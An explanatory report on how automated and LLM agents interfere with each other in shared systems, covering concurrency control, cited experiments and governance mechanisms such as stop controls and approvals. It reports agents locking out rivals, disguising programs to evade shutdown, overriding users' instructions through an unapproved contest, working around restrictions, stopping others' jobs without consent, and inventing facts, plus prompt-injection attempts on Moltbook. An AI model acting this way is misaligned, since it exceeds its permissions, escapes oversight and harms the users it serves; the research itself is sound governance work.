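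Companies can look for clashes before releasing a feature. Engineers write a precise description of what each feature should do, then use a program to search for sequences of events in which one feature breaks another's requirements. In the first example, the requirement might be that a call from Ann's phone never reaches Carl, and the program would find that Bob's forwarding violates it. This method needs accurate descriptions of all the features, which are hard to get when competing companies design them.

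The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of features. A system with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and engineers must also test each feature against a copy of itself on another phone, as with Bob's and Carl's forwarding. For 50 features, that makes 1,275 combinations. If each test took an hour, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 32 weeks. Testing all 19,600 groups of three different features at the same rate would take more than nine years.

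When engineers find a clash, they can decide which feature takes precedence. For example, they might rule that screening always overrides forwarding, so Ann's call would not go through. But to apply such a rule, the equipment that forwards Bob's calls needs information about the restriction on Ann's phone, or must request it from her phone company before completing the call.

Ranking all the features in one list is simpler than deciding each pair separately, and it can't produce a circle in which screening overrides forwarding, forwarding overrides a third feature, and that feature overrides screening. However, a single list may be too crude, because a lower-ranked feature may need to override a higher-ranked one in special cases, such as emergency calls.

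### A book priced at $23.7 million

Some harmful exchanges between two programs escalate instead of going back and forth. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen followed the prices two Amazon booksellers were asking for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. One seller's program set its price at about 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's, so each round of repricing raised both prices.

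Both rules may have made sense. The first seller undercut its competitor very slightly. Eisen guessed that the second had to charge more because it didn't own a copy and planned to buy one from the first if a customer ordered the book.

Each time both programs ran, they multiplied each price by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.268, so the prices doubled roughly every three rounds. The more expensive copy cost about $2.2 million on 8 April and $23.7 million by 18 April, an increase that matches ten rounds at one a day. The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed.

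If the product of the two multipliers had been below 1, the prices would have fallen instead. They could have stayed at an ordinary price only if the product had been exactly 1. Neither seller could have worked out which would happen from its own multiplier alone.

A search for repeated values would have missed the problem, because every price was new. A price limit would have stopped it. If the second seller had refused to charge more than $200, for example, the first would have settled at $199.66 and neither price would have changed again. The maximum number of copies stops the two autoscalers' loop in the same way, though in both cases the programs may settle at the limit instead of a sensible value.

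### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ mainly in how much the participants have to know about each other.

| Remedy | What participants have to do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, as in Kubernetes | Identify themselves and respect refusals | Programs force their changes, or affect each other through different fields |
| Labelling, as in email | Label automatic messages and check for labels | A program leaves out the label or ignores it |
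| Precedence, as in telephony | Accept a ranking and share enough information to apply it | Nobody has ranked a particular combination |
| Restricted preferences, as in routing | Limit their own choices and keep the hierarchy free of cycles | A relationship doesn't fit the permitted types |

Ownership would probably have been the best of these for Mathbot and FrescoBot. If Mathbot had owned the links on its index pages, the server could have rejected FrescoBot's first change and sent FrescoBot's operator the reason.

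The same remedy could have made matters worse for AnomieBOT and CyberBot II. If CyberBot II had owned the references it was damaging, the server would have refused AnomieBOT's repairs. Precedence has a similar weakness, since a faulty agent may hold the higher rank. Both remedies determine which agent's change stands without checking whether it is correct.

Labelling would have failed there too if it had made AnomieBOT ignore other bots' edits, because the references would have stayed broken. Labelling works for holiday replies because a missing reply does little harm. An agent that has to correct another agent's mistakes needs to respond to automatic changes at least once.

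Restricting preferences is the hardest remedy to design. Gao and Rexford could rely on an existing hierarchy of customers and providers, and they still needed a proof that their conditions were enough. But once such rules exist, a new participant doesn't have to test its choices against everyone else's or reveal them to competitors.

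## What happens when LLM agents share files and systems

Routers, autoscalers and email programs usually act within moments of reading a value. An LLM agent may read a file, spend several minutes deciding what to change, and then overwrite an edit that another agent made in the meantime. Researchers have studied such overwrites far more closely than revert loops among LLM agents, and a remedy for one problem may not prevent the other.

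### Lost updates and revert loops

In a lost update, an agent overwrites work it never saw. Suppose a settings file contains two lines, "timeout = 30" and "retries = 3". Agent A needs to raise the timeout to 60, and Agent B the retries to 5. Both read the file, and A saves its version first. B then saves the whole file with 5 retries and the old timeout of 30, which erases A's change even though the two changes were compatible.

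In a revert loop, the agents' instructions conflict. If A must keep the timeout at 60 and B must keep it at 30, each will change the line after reading the other's value. Better timing would not stop this, as the loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot showed. It would have saved A's work in the first example, because B would have kept the new timeout if it had read the file after A saved it.

Agents can also interfere with each other without overwriting anything. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a file of shared functions and writes new code that uses one of them. While it is writing, a second agent renames the function. The agents edited different files and each did its job properly, but the program no longer works. The first agent relied on a stale read, meaning information that was correct when the agent read it but has since changed.

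### How much evidence there is

Lost updates are easy to produce in an experiment. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to the same item with no protection, and some work silently disappeared in all 20 trials. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten pairs of office and server-repair tasks, with the second task in each pair designed to interfere with the first. When two agents worked at the same time without coordination, only 13 percent of trials ended in a state that running the tasks one after the other could have produced. Both experiments were designed to cause conflicts, so their figures don't measure how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

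Users' fault reports suggest that people rarely identify lost updates as the problem. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 software projects and found 944 that described a multi-agent problem. Their categories include badly managed state in parallel work and updates that agents overwrite or drop. Judging by the counts they give for the most common types, neither category can include more than 40 reports, or about 4 percent of the 944. The true number of incidents could be much higher, because a lost update produces no error message.

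Some published estimates are higher but include other faults. In one audit, 36.9 percent of failures fell into a category called "inter-agent misalignment", which Yang and colleagues attribute to stale reads and inconsistent state. According to Lyu and colleagues, cases where agents unknowingly act on the same resource are only one part of that category.

Few revert loops among LLM agents have been documented. The closest case is an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. Rehman and colleagues list "infinite execution loops" among the faults users report, but their example involves tasks that repeat without finishing, not agents that undo each other's work.

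Research on pull requests, in which programmers or agents propose changes to shared code, hasn't yet shown how often agents keep reversing each other's work. *AgenticFlict* (2026) is a large collection of merge conflicts from coding agents' pull requests on GitHub. A merge conflict shows that two proposals clash, but not that either agent keeps reversing the other. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) calls the interaction of agents working simultaneously on shared code a "critical void" in research. Two newer benchmarks, CooperBench and BulkPR-Bench, test interacting agents or whole queues of proposals, according to *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026). A coding agent and a review agent could also get into a loop, for example if one kept adding an error check and the other kept asking for its removal, but how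 often this happens is unknown.

### Three ways to protect a file

Database engineers solved the lost-update problem decades ago with techniques known as concurrency control. The main ones would preserve both changes to the settings file, as would the separate copies that programmers use.

A lock reserves the file for one agent at a time. Agent A takes the lock, reads the file, works out its change, saves it and releases the lock. Agent B has to wait until then. By the time B reads the file, the timeout is already 60, so B's version keeps that value.

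Separate copies let both agents work at once. A changes the timeout in one copy and B changes the retries in the other. A merge program, such as the one in the version-control system Git, compares both copies with the original, finds that the agents changed different lines, and combines the changes. If both agents had changed the same line in different ways, the program would report a conflict for somebody to resolve.

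A system that checks at write time numbers each version of the file. If B reads version 1 and A saves version 2 before B saves its change, the system rejects B's change because it is based on version 1. B then has to read version 2 and work out its change again. Kubernetes' field ownership can also reject a change, but because another program manages the field, not because the change is based on out-of-date information.

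Giving each agent its own copy of the workspace seems to work well for code. Yang and colleagues cite a study called CAID in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3 percent, agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5 percent, and a single agent scored 57.2 percent. Adding agents therefore helped only when each had its own copy.

When agents work on separate copies of the same files, someone still has to combine the copies. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based game in a shared code repository. In the groups of 80, agents using two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and left most of them unresolved. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and merged most of its work.

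A line-by-line merge also misses the renamed function, because the two agents edited different files. An operator usually can't give each agent its own copy of a live system, such as a Kubernetes cluster serving customers.

Khan's system, S-Bus, extends the write-time check to catch stale reads by recording everything an agent fetches through it. If an agent writes a script for one type of database while another agent changes the shared plan to a different type, S-Bus rejects the script because the plan has changed, even though no one else has touched the script. In one experiment, agents saved 590 of 639 changes on the basis of outdated information without this check, and none of 638 with it.

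The improvement may matter less than it appears. In another 600 trials where each agent wrote only to its own item, an LLM judged the results coherent whether the agents' information was current or stale. S-Bus's record of what agents read is also incomplete, because agents often rely on something they read several steps earlier. In a given step, S-Bus recorded agents fetching only 26 percent of the items they used. Keeping the record for a whole session helps, but Khan estimates that it still covers less than 70 percent of what the agents relied on.

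### Why long thinking times are costly

A database program might hold a lock for ten milliseconds, so if six programs need the same record at once, the last one waits 50 milliseconds. If six LLM agents each need to lock the same file for ten minutes to read it, work out a change and save it, the last one waits 50 minutes. Agents also tend to read far more files than they change, and may read an entire code repository, so each one may lock many files that others need.

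Checking at write time avoids the waiting but wastes work. Suppose the same six agents start together and each attempt takes ten minutes. In the first round, one agent saves its change and the other five have to start again. Another succeeds in the second round, and so on. The last agent still finishes after an hour, and the operator has paid for 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 attempts to complete six tasks.

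Lyu and colleagues measured both costs by running each of their ten task pairs ten times with each method. The table compares each method with running the two agents one after the other. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for.

| Method | Speed | Token cost | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times as fast | About the same | 87% of trials ended wrongly |
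| Locks | 1.04 times as fast | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Check, then restart | 0.93 times as fast | 1.83 times as high | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| Notification, as in CoAgent | 1.4 times as fast | 1.15 times as high | An agent misjudged a change in 5% of trials |

A deadlock occurs when two agents are each waiting for the other to release a lock. For example, both agents can hold a lock for reading the same file and want to change it, but neither can do so until the other releases its lock. The system has to pick one agent, undo its changes and make it start again.

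### Asking the agent whether a change matters

Unlike a database program, an LLM agent can read a description of a change and judge whether it affects its current plan. CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, uses this ability. The plan is probably still sound if another agent has added a line to a log. If the other agent has changed a value that the plan depends on, the first agent may need to redo only one step.

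One of their tests took place on a Kubernetes cluster where a faulty update had left three services running the wrong version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair all the affected services. Agent B had to prepare a "canary", a trial copy of one of those services that would later receive a small share of real traffic. The uncoordinated run went wrong in four steps:

1. A listed the services that needed repair. The canary did not exist yet.
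2. B looked up which version the original service was running, and found the faulty one.
3. B created the canary with the faulty version.
4. A repaired the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty software. Running the agents one at a time, in either order, would have avoided this. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A would have found the canary and repaired it too.

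Running the agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds. With locks, the agents deadlocked, B had to start again, and the job took 53.1 seconds. Checking and restarting took 63.7 seconds. With CoAgent, B received a notice as soon as A repaired the original service. B looked up the version again, corrected that setting on the canary and kept the rest of its work. The job took 32.8 seconds, a second longer than the run that failed.

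To guarantee a correct result, CoAgent also ranks the agents before they start and notifies each one only about changes by agents ranked above it. If a higher-ranked agent changes something after a lower-ranked one has, CoAgent undoes the lower-ranked agent's change and applies both in order of rank. Every tool therefore needs a specification of what it reads and changes, and most need a way to undo their work. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, have to wait until all higher-ranked agents have finished.

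The 5 percent of trials that failed did so because an agent received a notice but misjudged its importance. Lyu and colleagues used a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash, so a stronger one might make fewer mistakes. But ten pairs of tasks, all designed to conflict, are a narrow basis for predicting the error rate in a large fleet.

### Ordering tasks before the agents start

An operator can also try to prevent interference at the planning stage, by running agents in parallel only on independent tasks. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) tested this in *Tracking State Footprints* on four coding tasks, using two Claude models and four scheduling methods, and averaged the results over five runs.

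Their most instructive task was to remove an outdated feature from Django, a widely used web framework. One agent changed the central definition, and three others then updated the code that used it. This took about 40 percent less time than working in sequence, but it produced errors. Two agents had separate areas of the code to update, yet both changed the same test file, and one version overwrote the other. One of these two was also working on code that depended on a detail deleted from the central definition. It had started after the deletion, so putting the tasks in order was not enough, and the plan also had to account for which code relied on that detail.

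The researchers gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which found the missing dependencies and produced a new plan. The new plan worked with both models and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one, but most of the time saved by the faulty plan disappeared once the agents waited where they needed to.

Strict coordination isn't always worth the delay. On the easiest task, agents working without coordination repaired earlier mistakes themselves and finished up to 2.4 times as fast. On two other tasks, the plans were defective under every schedule because the planning models had only a limited diagnosis of the problem.

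### When nobody checks the combined result

In the canary test, Agent A's final check was its last chance to catch the mistake. The check listed the new canary, but A treated it as outside the incident it had to fix. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated this kind of behaviour as "diffusion of responsibility", psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less in an emergency when others are present.

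Researchers compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The agents could not meet both requirements and had to choose between safety and cost.

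Teams often chose differently from single agents. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator can't safely infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

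The coders mostly did what the manager asked. But teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task. An LLM identified the behaviours from transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but it had been told how each run ended, which may have influenced its judgement. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

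The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this team caught a share of cases that was on average 32 percentage points higher than the ordinary team's. The safety lead alone added 26 points and the document alone added 15, though both were less consistent across models. The combination also worked well on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, where it left a gap of 8 points.

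Other sensible measures were unreliable, including group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling every coder to take responsibility for the safety of the whole system. The last result is especially useful for operators, because adding the same safety instruction to every agent is the easiest remedy to try. Unlike the other coders, a designated lead has the whole system as its task.

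### One agent for each user

All the agents in those teams worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams in which each agent represented a different user and all the agents needed the same limited resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that received every user's request, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. The table shows results for three of the settings when the agents could message each other.

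| Setting and measure | Model | One agent per user | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: value of completed work, as a share of the maximum | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline: value of merged work, as a share of the maximum | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Fully booked clinic: urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | Opus 5 | 70% | 85% |
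| | Sonnet 5 | 45% | 60% |

The clinic figures come from scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap almost disappeared for some models.

In the fourth setting, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 65 to 77 percent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that contradicted the request, such as removing a dish the user had asked for. These edits resemble the first step of a revert loop, but Paliskara and colleagues did not report how often the agents kept reversing each other, or show that the edits caused the teams' poor results.

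Late reading was a more likely cause. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs, that agent ordered before the message reached it. The researchers then repeated failed runs with a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73 percent of these runs, compared with 46 percent of runs repeated unchanged. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference.

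A lead did help with the shared computing budget, where agents in large teams often did nothing. As the teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, sometimes stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times a run. Runs with this interference usually completed more valuable work overall, so an operator who looked only at the group's total would miss the harm to individual users.

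The single coordinator is a useful comparison but often impractical. It needs access to everyone's requests, and users from rival companies may not agree to share theirs or to let one agent decide between competing requests.

### What an order of changes can't settle

Concurrency control makes agents behave as if they had worked one at a time, which is enough when their tasks are compatible. But suppose agent A must keep a timeout at 60 and agent B must keep it at 30. With a lock, A sets it to 60, then B sets it to 30. The lock has worked correctly, because both agents read the current value and neither lost work by accident. If they run again the next day, they will make the same conflicting changes.

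A write-time check would allow all these changes too, because each agent bases its edit on the latest version. Giving each agent a separate copy might reveal the problem, depending on the starting value. If the timeout starts at 45, both agents change the line and the merge program reports a conflict. If it is already 30, only A changes it, the merge succeeds, and B changes it back to 30 on its next run.

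CoAgent's ranking can end a loop, but one of the agents may not get the result its instructions require. Lyu and colleagues give an example with two numbers, x and y, in which one agent sets x to half of y and the other sets y to half of x. Suppose both numbers start at 16. If each agent responds to the other's changes, x falls to 8, y to 4, x to 2, and so on without end. If the first agent ranks higher, it sets x to 8 and isn't told what the second does. The second sets y to 4, and both stop. This result is correct if each agent had to halve a number once, but if the first agent was instructed to keep x at half of y, it has failed, because x is now twice y.

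Lyu and colleagues state this limit explicitly. Their guarantee assumes that the tasks are compatible in any order the agents do them, and they classify any other failure as a fault in the instructions.

Khan found that protecting every agent's contribution can make the result worse. In 180 trials, several agents wrote to one shared text. With the write-time check, no contribution disappeared, but an LLM judged that every final text contradicted itself. Without the check, later contributions overwrote earlier ones, and 85.6 percent of the texts contradicted themselves. The agents needed someone to decide which statements should stay.

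Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages shows what LLM agents may do when nobody makes that decision. The agents in each run were copies of the same model. None knew about the others at first, and all could change the computer that ran the program. After observing similar behaviour in real use, Anthropic ran the four-hour test 120 times with each model.

The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work, whereas simple bots like Mathbot cannot notice this. But they assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and many escalated the conflict. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' software, and disguised their own programs so that the others would not shut them down. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or had not ended after four hours. With Mythos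 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked out the others.

The difference between models is encouraging, but the setting was extreme because the three orders could not all be carried out and the agents had enough access to disable each other. Anthropic also tested only its own models, with three copies of the same one in each run, so the results may not apply to fleets that combine different models.

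When agents make a truce, they can also settle a question they had no authority to decide. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust considered which measures would look neutral to the others but favour its own version. The other two accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions, although no person had agreed to the contest or its rules.

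## Which rules carry over to fleets of LLM agents

The Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict over programming languages with a contest that no person had approved. On Wikipedia, people make such decisions, and the site's rules determine who may run a bot, what it may change and who can stop it. Editors developed those rules for simple programs on a website where anyone can inspect an edit and undo it. LLM agents often work under different conditions, so most of the rules need changes and some don't work.

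### What Wikipedia's rules depend on

Wikipedia's rules rely on six conditions. A company can meet most of them in its own fleet, though it takes some effort. They are much harder to meet when agents with different owners interact on the open internet.

| Condition | In one company's fleet | Among many owners on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable behaviour | Only roughly, and a new model can change it | Only roughly, and owners may change models without notice |
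| One account per agent | Yes, if the company issues separate accounts | No, because an owner can open new accounts |
| A reachable operator | Yes, if every agent has a named owner | Often not |
| A public log | The log can be complete, but only staff can see it | Each organisation has only its own part |
| Cheap reversal | For most files and settings, but not for emails or payments | Only if the other party cooperates |
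| People with time to look | Only if the company pays them | Usually nobody has the job |

Wikipedia falls between these two settings. Its bots have many owners, but they all edit through one site, which can refuse their edits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this federated governance. Under this arrangement, several organisations run their own agents but accept shared rules, which a platform may set. The platform can use many of the controls a single company can, but only on its own systems.

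An editor can restore a Wikipedia page in seconds, but a company can't recall an email and needs a supplier's agreement to cancel a binding order. Reversal is uncommon even within an agent's own records. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

A company also has to pay for the reviewing that Wikipedia gets from volunteers. If 200 agents each made 50 changes a day, checking all 10,000 at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or eight hours each for 42 people. If software cleared the routine changes and left 2 percent for a person to review, one reviewer could check those in under seven hours. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest planting known mistakes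 in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

### Ten mechanisms compared

The table gives a verdict on each mechanism in both settings. The last column gives the main reason for it.

| Mechanism | One company's fleet | Many owners, no shared platform | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each task | Needs change | Fails | A new model can alter approved behaviour, and nobody can require approval on the open internet |
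| Trial | Needs change | Needs change | The same agent may act differently on the next run |
| Named operator | Carries over | Needs change | Owners can hide or change identities |
| Exclusion tags | Needs change | Fails | A model may ignore a tag, and strangers can write one |
| Rate limits | Carries over | Needs change | An owner can divide work among accounts |
| Revert caps | Needs change | Needs change | An agent can undo a change without restoring the old text |
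| Stop controls | Needs change | Needs change | They must work without the agent's cooperation and reach any agents it has started |
| Appeal | Carries over | Needs change | Somebody needs authority over both agents |
| Single source of truth | Carries over | Needs change | Rivals have to agree on who maintains the record |
| Declared ownership | Carries over | Needs change | A server must enforce it, and owners must mean the same thing by the same words |

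### Approval after a change of model

On Wikipedia, an approval can stay in force for many years. An approval for an LLM agent can easily outlast the model that reviewers tested, and the agent may start behaving differently whenever its model changes. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, warns that providers don't always announce updates to the models they host, and that they retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release.

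*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an operator replaces the model and changes nothing else. Three models received the same instructions and the same record of past decisions, then worked through workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields. In each scenario, a follow-up message challenged the agent's first decision. After that challenge, Gemma followed the rules in 97.1 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5 percent and GLM in 93.8 percent.

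Swapping GLM and Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 percentage points, more than the variation between repeated runs of either model. In 10,000 similar decisions, GLM would break about 620 rules and Gemma about 290. Swapping GLM and DeepSeek made no measurable difference. Gemma and DeepSeek differed by 2.5 points, which was barely statistically significant. The three models came from different developers, so an update to one developer's model might change behaviour less.

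*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model version changes and reinstating it only after it passes new tests. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose requiring operators to re-register an agent whenever they change its definition, such as its prompt or tools. Before each task, the system would compare a hash of the current definition with the registered one. However, if a provider updated a model without changing its name, the definition and its hash could stay the same.

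European law may also require a new assessment when an unplanned change affects a system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Gradual changes in an agent's behaviour are the hardest to classify.

A sensible approval would cover a particular task, model version and set of permissions, and would have an end date. The operator would test a new version while the old one kept running, if the provider offered both. The operator could also run a small, fixed set of test tasks every day to catch unannounced updates. Suspending every agent at once could do more harm than good, since some of them may be repairing others' mistakes.

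The restrictions in an approval need dates as well. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, found that nothing alerted people when a new model made a rule unnecessary. It recommends recording which model version prompted each rule and when to retest the rule.

### Trials that test actions

Kang and colleagues also asked each agent beforehand how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, but then broke them in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs, depending on the model. An operator who relied on the agents' answers would have found no difference between the models.

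Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it follows, although it is still useful for spotting trouble. Reviewers should therefore judge a trial by the log of what the agent did rather than by the agent's later explanation.

A trial should also include obstacles. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A reviewer can test for this by withdrawing a permission the agent needs and checking whether it stops, asks for help or tries another route.

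Each test needs repeating, because one clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean. By the rule of thumb used earlier for log samples, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent after 30 clean runs.

### Approvals that go out of date during a task

An approval can become invalid while an agent is still acting on it. Suppose a team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to spend one more. If the system checks both requests before either payment goes through, it approves both and the team spends 11. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorization.

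Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, protects the information behind a decision until the action is complete. In one test, 256 requests competed for a budget with room for 50. A simple check before each payment let through about 79 on average, while MasuGate let through exactly 50.

The problem gets worse when a person has to approve the action, because another agent may spend the money while the request is waiting. The system can recheck the budget after the person approves the purchase, but may then have to reject it. In a test where other agents wanted the same money, this happened to every pending approval. When MasuGate reserved the money first, every approval remained valid. But the reservations slowed other work. With 64 teams, 12 percent of unrelated requests finished during the one-second approval period, compared with 18 percent when MasuGate rechecked the budget instead.

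A simulated purchasing system produced similar results. One existing governance tool completed an average of 72 orders, of which 59 were valid, and another completed 108, of which 66 were valid. MasuGate completed 71, all of them valid. These tests used scripted programs instead of LLMs, and the guarantee holds only if every change to the budget goes through MasuGate.

Like the methods for protecting shared files, MasuGate doesn't resolve conflicting mandates by itself. Somebody still has to write a policy that decides which agent's change should stand.

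### Checking an agent's whole path

Some violations appear only in a sequence of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential database and to send emails, but not to email what it read there. Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each action against everything the agent has already done in the task.

A program outside the agent would receive the agent's identity, the steps it has taken, its next action and a record shared across the fleet. Each policy would then return a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would break that policy. Based on the combined result, the program would allow the action, pause it for advice or approval, or end the task.

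Detecting revert loops would require the shared record, because an agent that returns to a file every night starts a new path each time, and that path doesn't include the previous night's undo. Kaptein and colleagues use the record mainly for sensitive data and delegation, but an operator could add a list of undone changes. A policy could then stop an agent at its second undo, as suggested earlier for Wikipedia's bots.

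Combining the policies is harder. If they return p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the combined risk is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If ten policies each return a risk of 0.05, the combined risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, so the system might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula is exact only if the ten risks are independent. If all ten policies react to the same harmless email, the formula counts that email as ten separate risks.

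Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that large sets of policies may block too much and that nobody yet has enough data to make the scores reliable probabilities. Their framework covers only agents within one organisation, and an agent that can write and run its own code may be able to bypass the checks. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, which is developing such a system.

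### Tags, limits and stop controls

An exclusion tag works only if the agent looks for it and obeys it. An LLM agent may read the tag and still decide that its task justifies an exception. But an agent that obeyed every notice it found would also be dangerous, because strangers could control it by posting notices. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

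The website or file server should therefore enforce the exclusion itself, so that the edit fails whatever the model outputs. A site can do this for its own pages, but nobody can enforce a general request that agents across the open internet leave a subject or a person alone.

Rate limits need less change because they count actions, regardless of which program takes them. Like Wikipedia's three-revert rule, they should cover all of an owner's accounts together. They won't stop a loop that runs slowly enough to stay under the limit.

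Revert caps work well for exact values, such as a timeout that keeps changing between 30 and 60, but they are harder to apply to prose. If one agent keeps removing a safety warning and another keeps writing a new one in different words, the page never returns to an earlier version, so comparing hashes would find no reverts. The cap should count how often the warning disappears and reappears, which may require a person or a separate model to judge whether two passages serve the same purpose.

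A stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation, for example by cancelling its passwords and access to tools. It also has to reach any agents the stopped agent has started. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown to these sub-agents and giving each a time limit in case the signal fails. If an agent stops halfway through a task, somebody must check what it left unfinished.

### Operators, identifiers and registries

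Within a company, Wikipedia's requirement for a responsible operator carries over almost unchanged. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a registry that links each agent's identifier to its model version, its settings and a named person responsible for the agent. Each agent needs its own identifier. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents built from the same release can share a model hash, so the hash alone can't show which agent made a change.

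Identifying agents with many owners is harder. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes proposals for identifiers similar to business registrations and for levels of registration modelled on company law. The EU's AI register already records some systems and their providers, but it doesn't control what a system does after registration, and it probably doesn't cover most agents.

Delegation between agents creates another gap. If one person's agent asks a second agent for help and the second starts a third, the record should show whose authority the third is using. *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covered delegation from start to finish. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether identity systems for agents would work at scale.

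Whoever runs a central registry could exclude a competitor's agents or learn what people use their agents for, and a registry failure could interrupt every service that depends on it. Decentralised identifiers avoid reliance on one provider by using cryptography to generate unique names. But a blocked agent can return under a new name unless something ties these names to a real owner.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines a compromise in China's national system for identifying agents. Businesses that deal with an agent don't learn who owns it, but an authorised body can find out through a legal process. A similar arrangement could have helped the Wikipedia editors who wanted TomWikiAssist's operator to take responsibility but weren't allowed to reveal who that was. It would be less useful to people who distrust the authority that can identify them.

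### Shared records and declared ownership

A single source of truth removes conflicts between copies, whatever kind of agent maintains them. LLM agents also bring a new problem, because they can invent a fact, save it and then treat the saved version as confirmation.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent using OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. For four days, four agents searched for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A shared record should therefore show where each fact came from and whether anyone has checked it.

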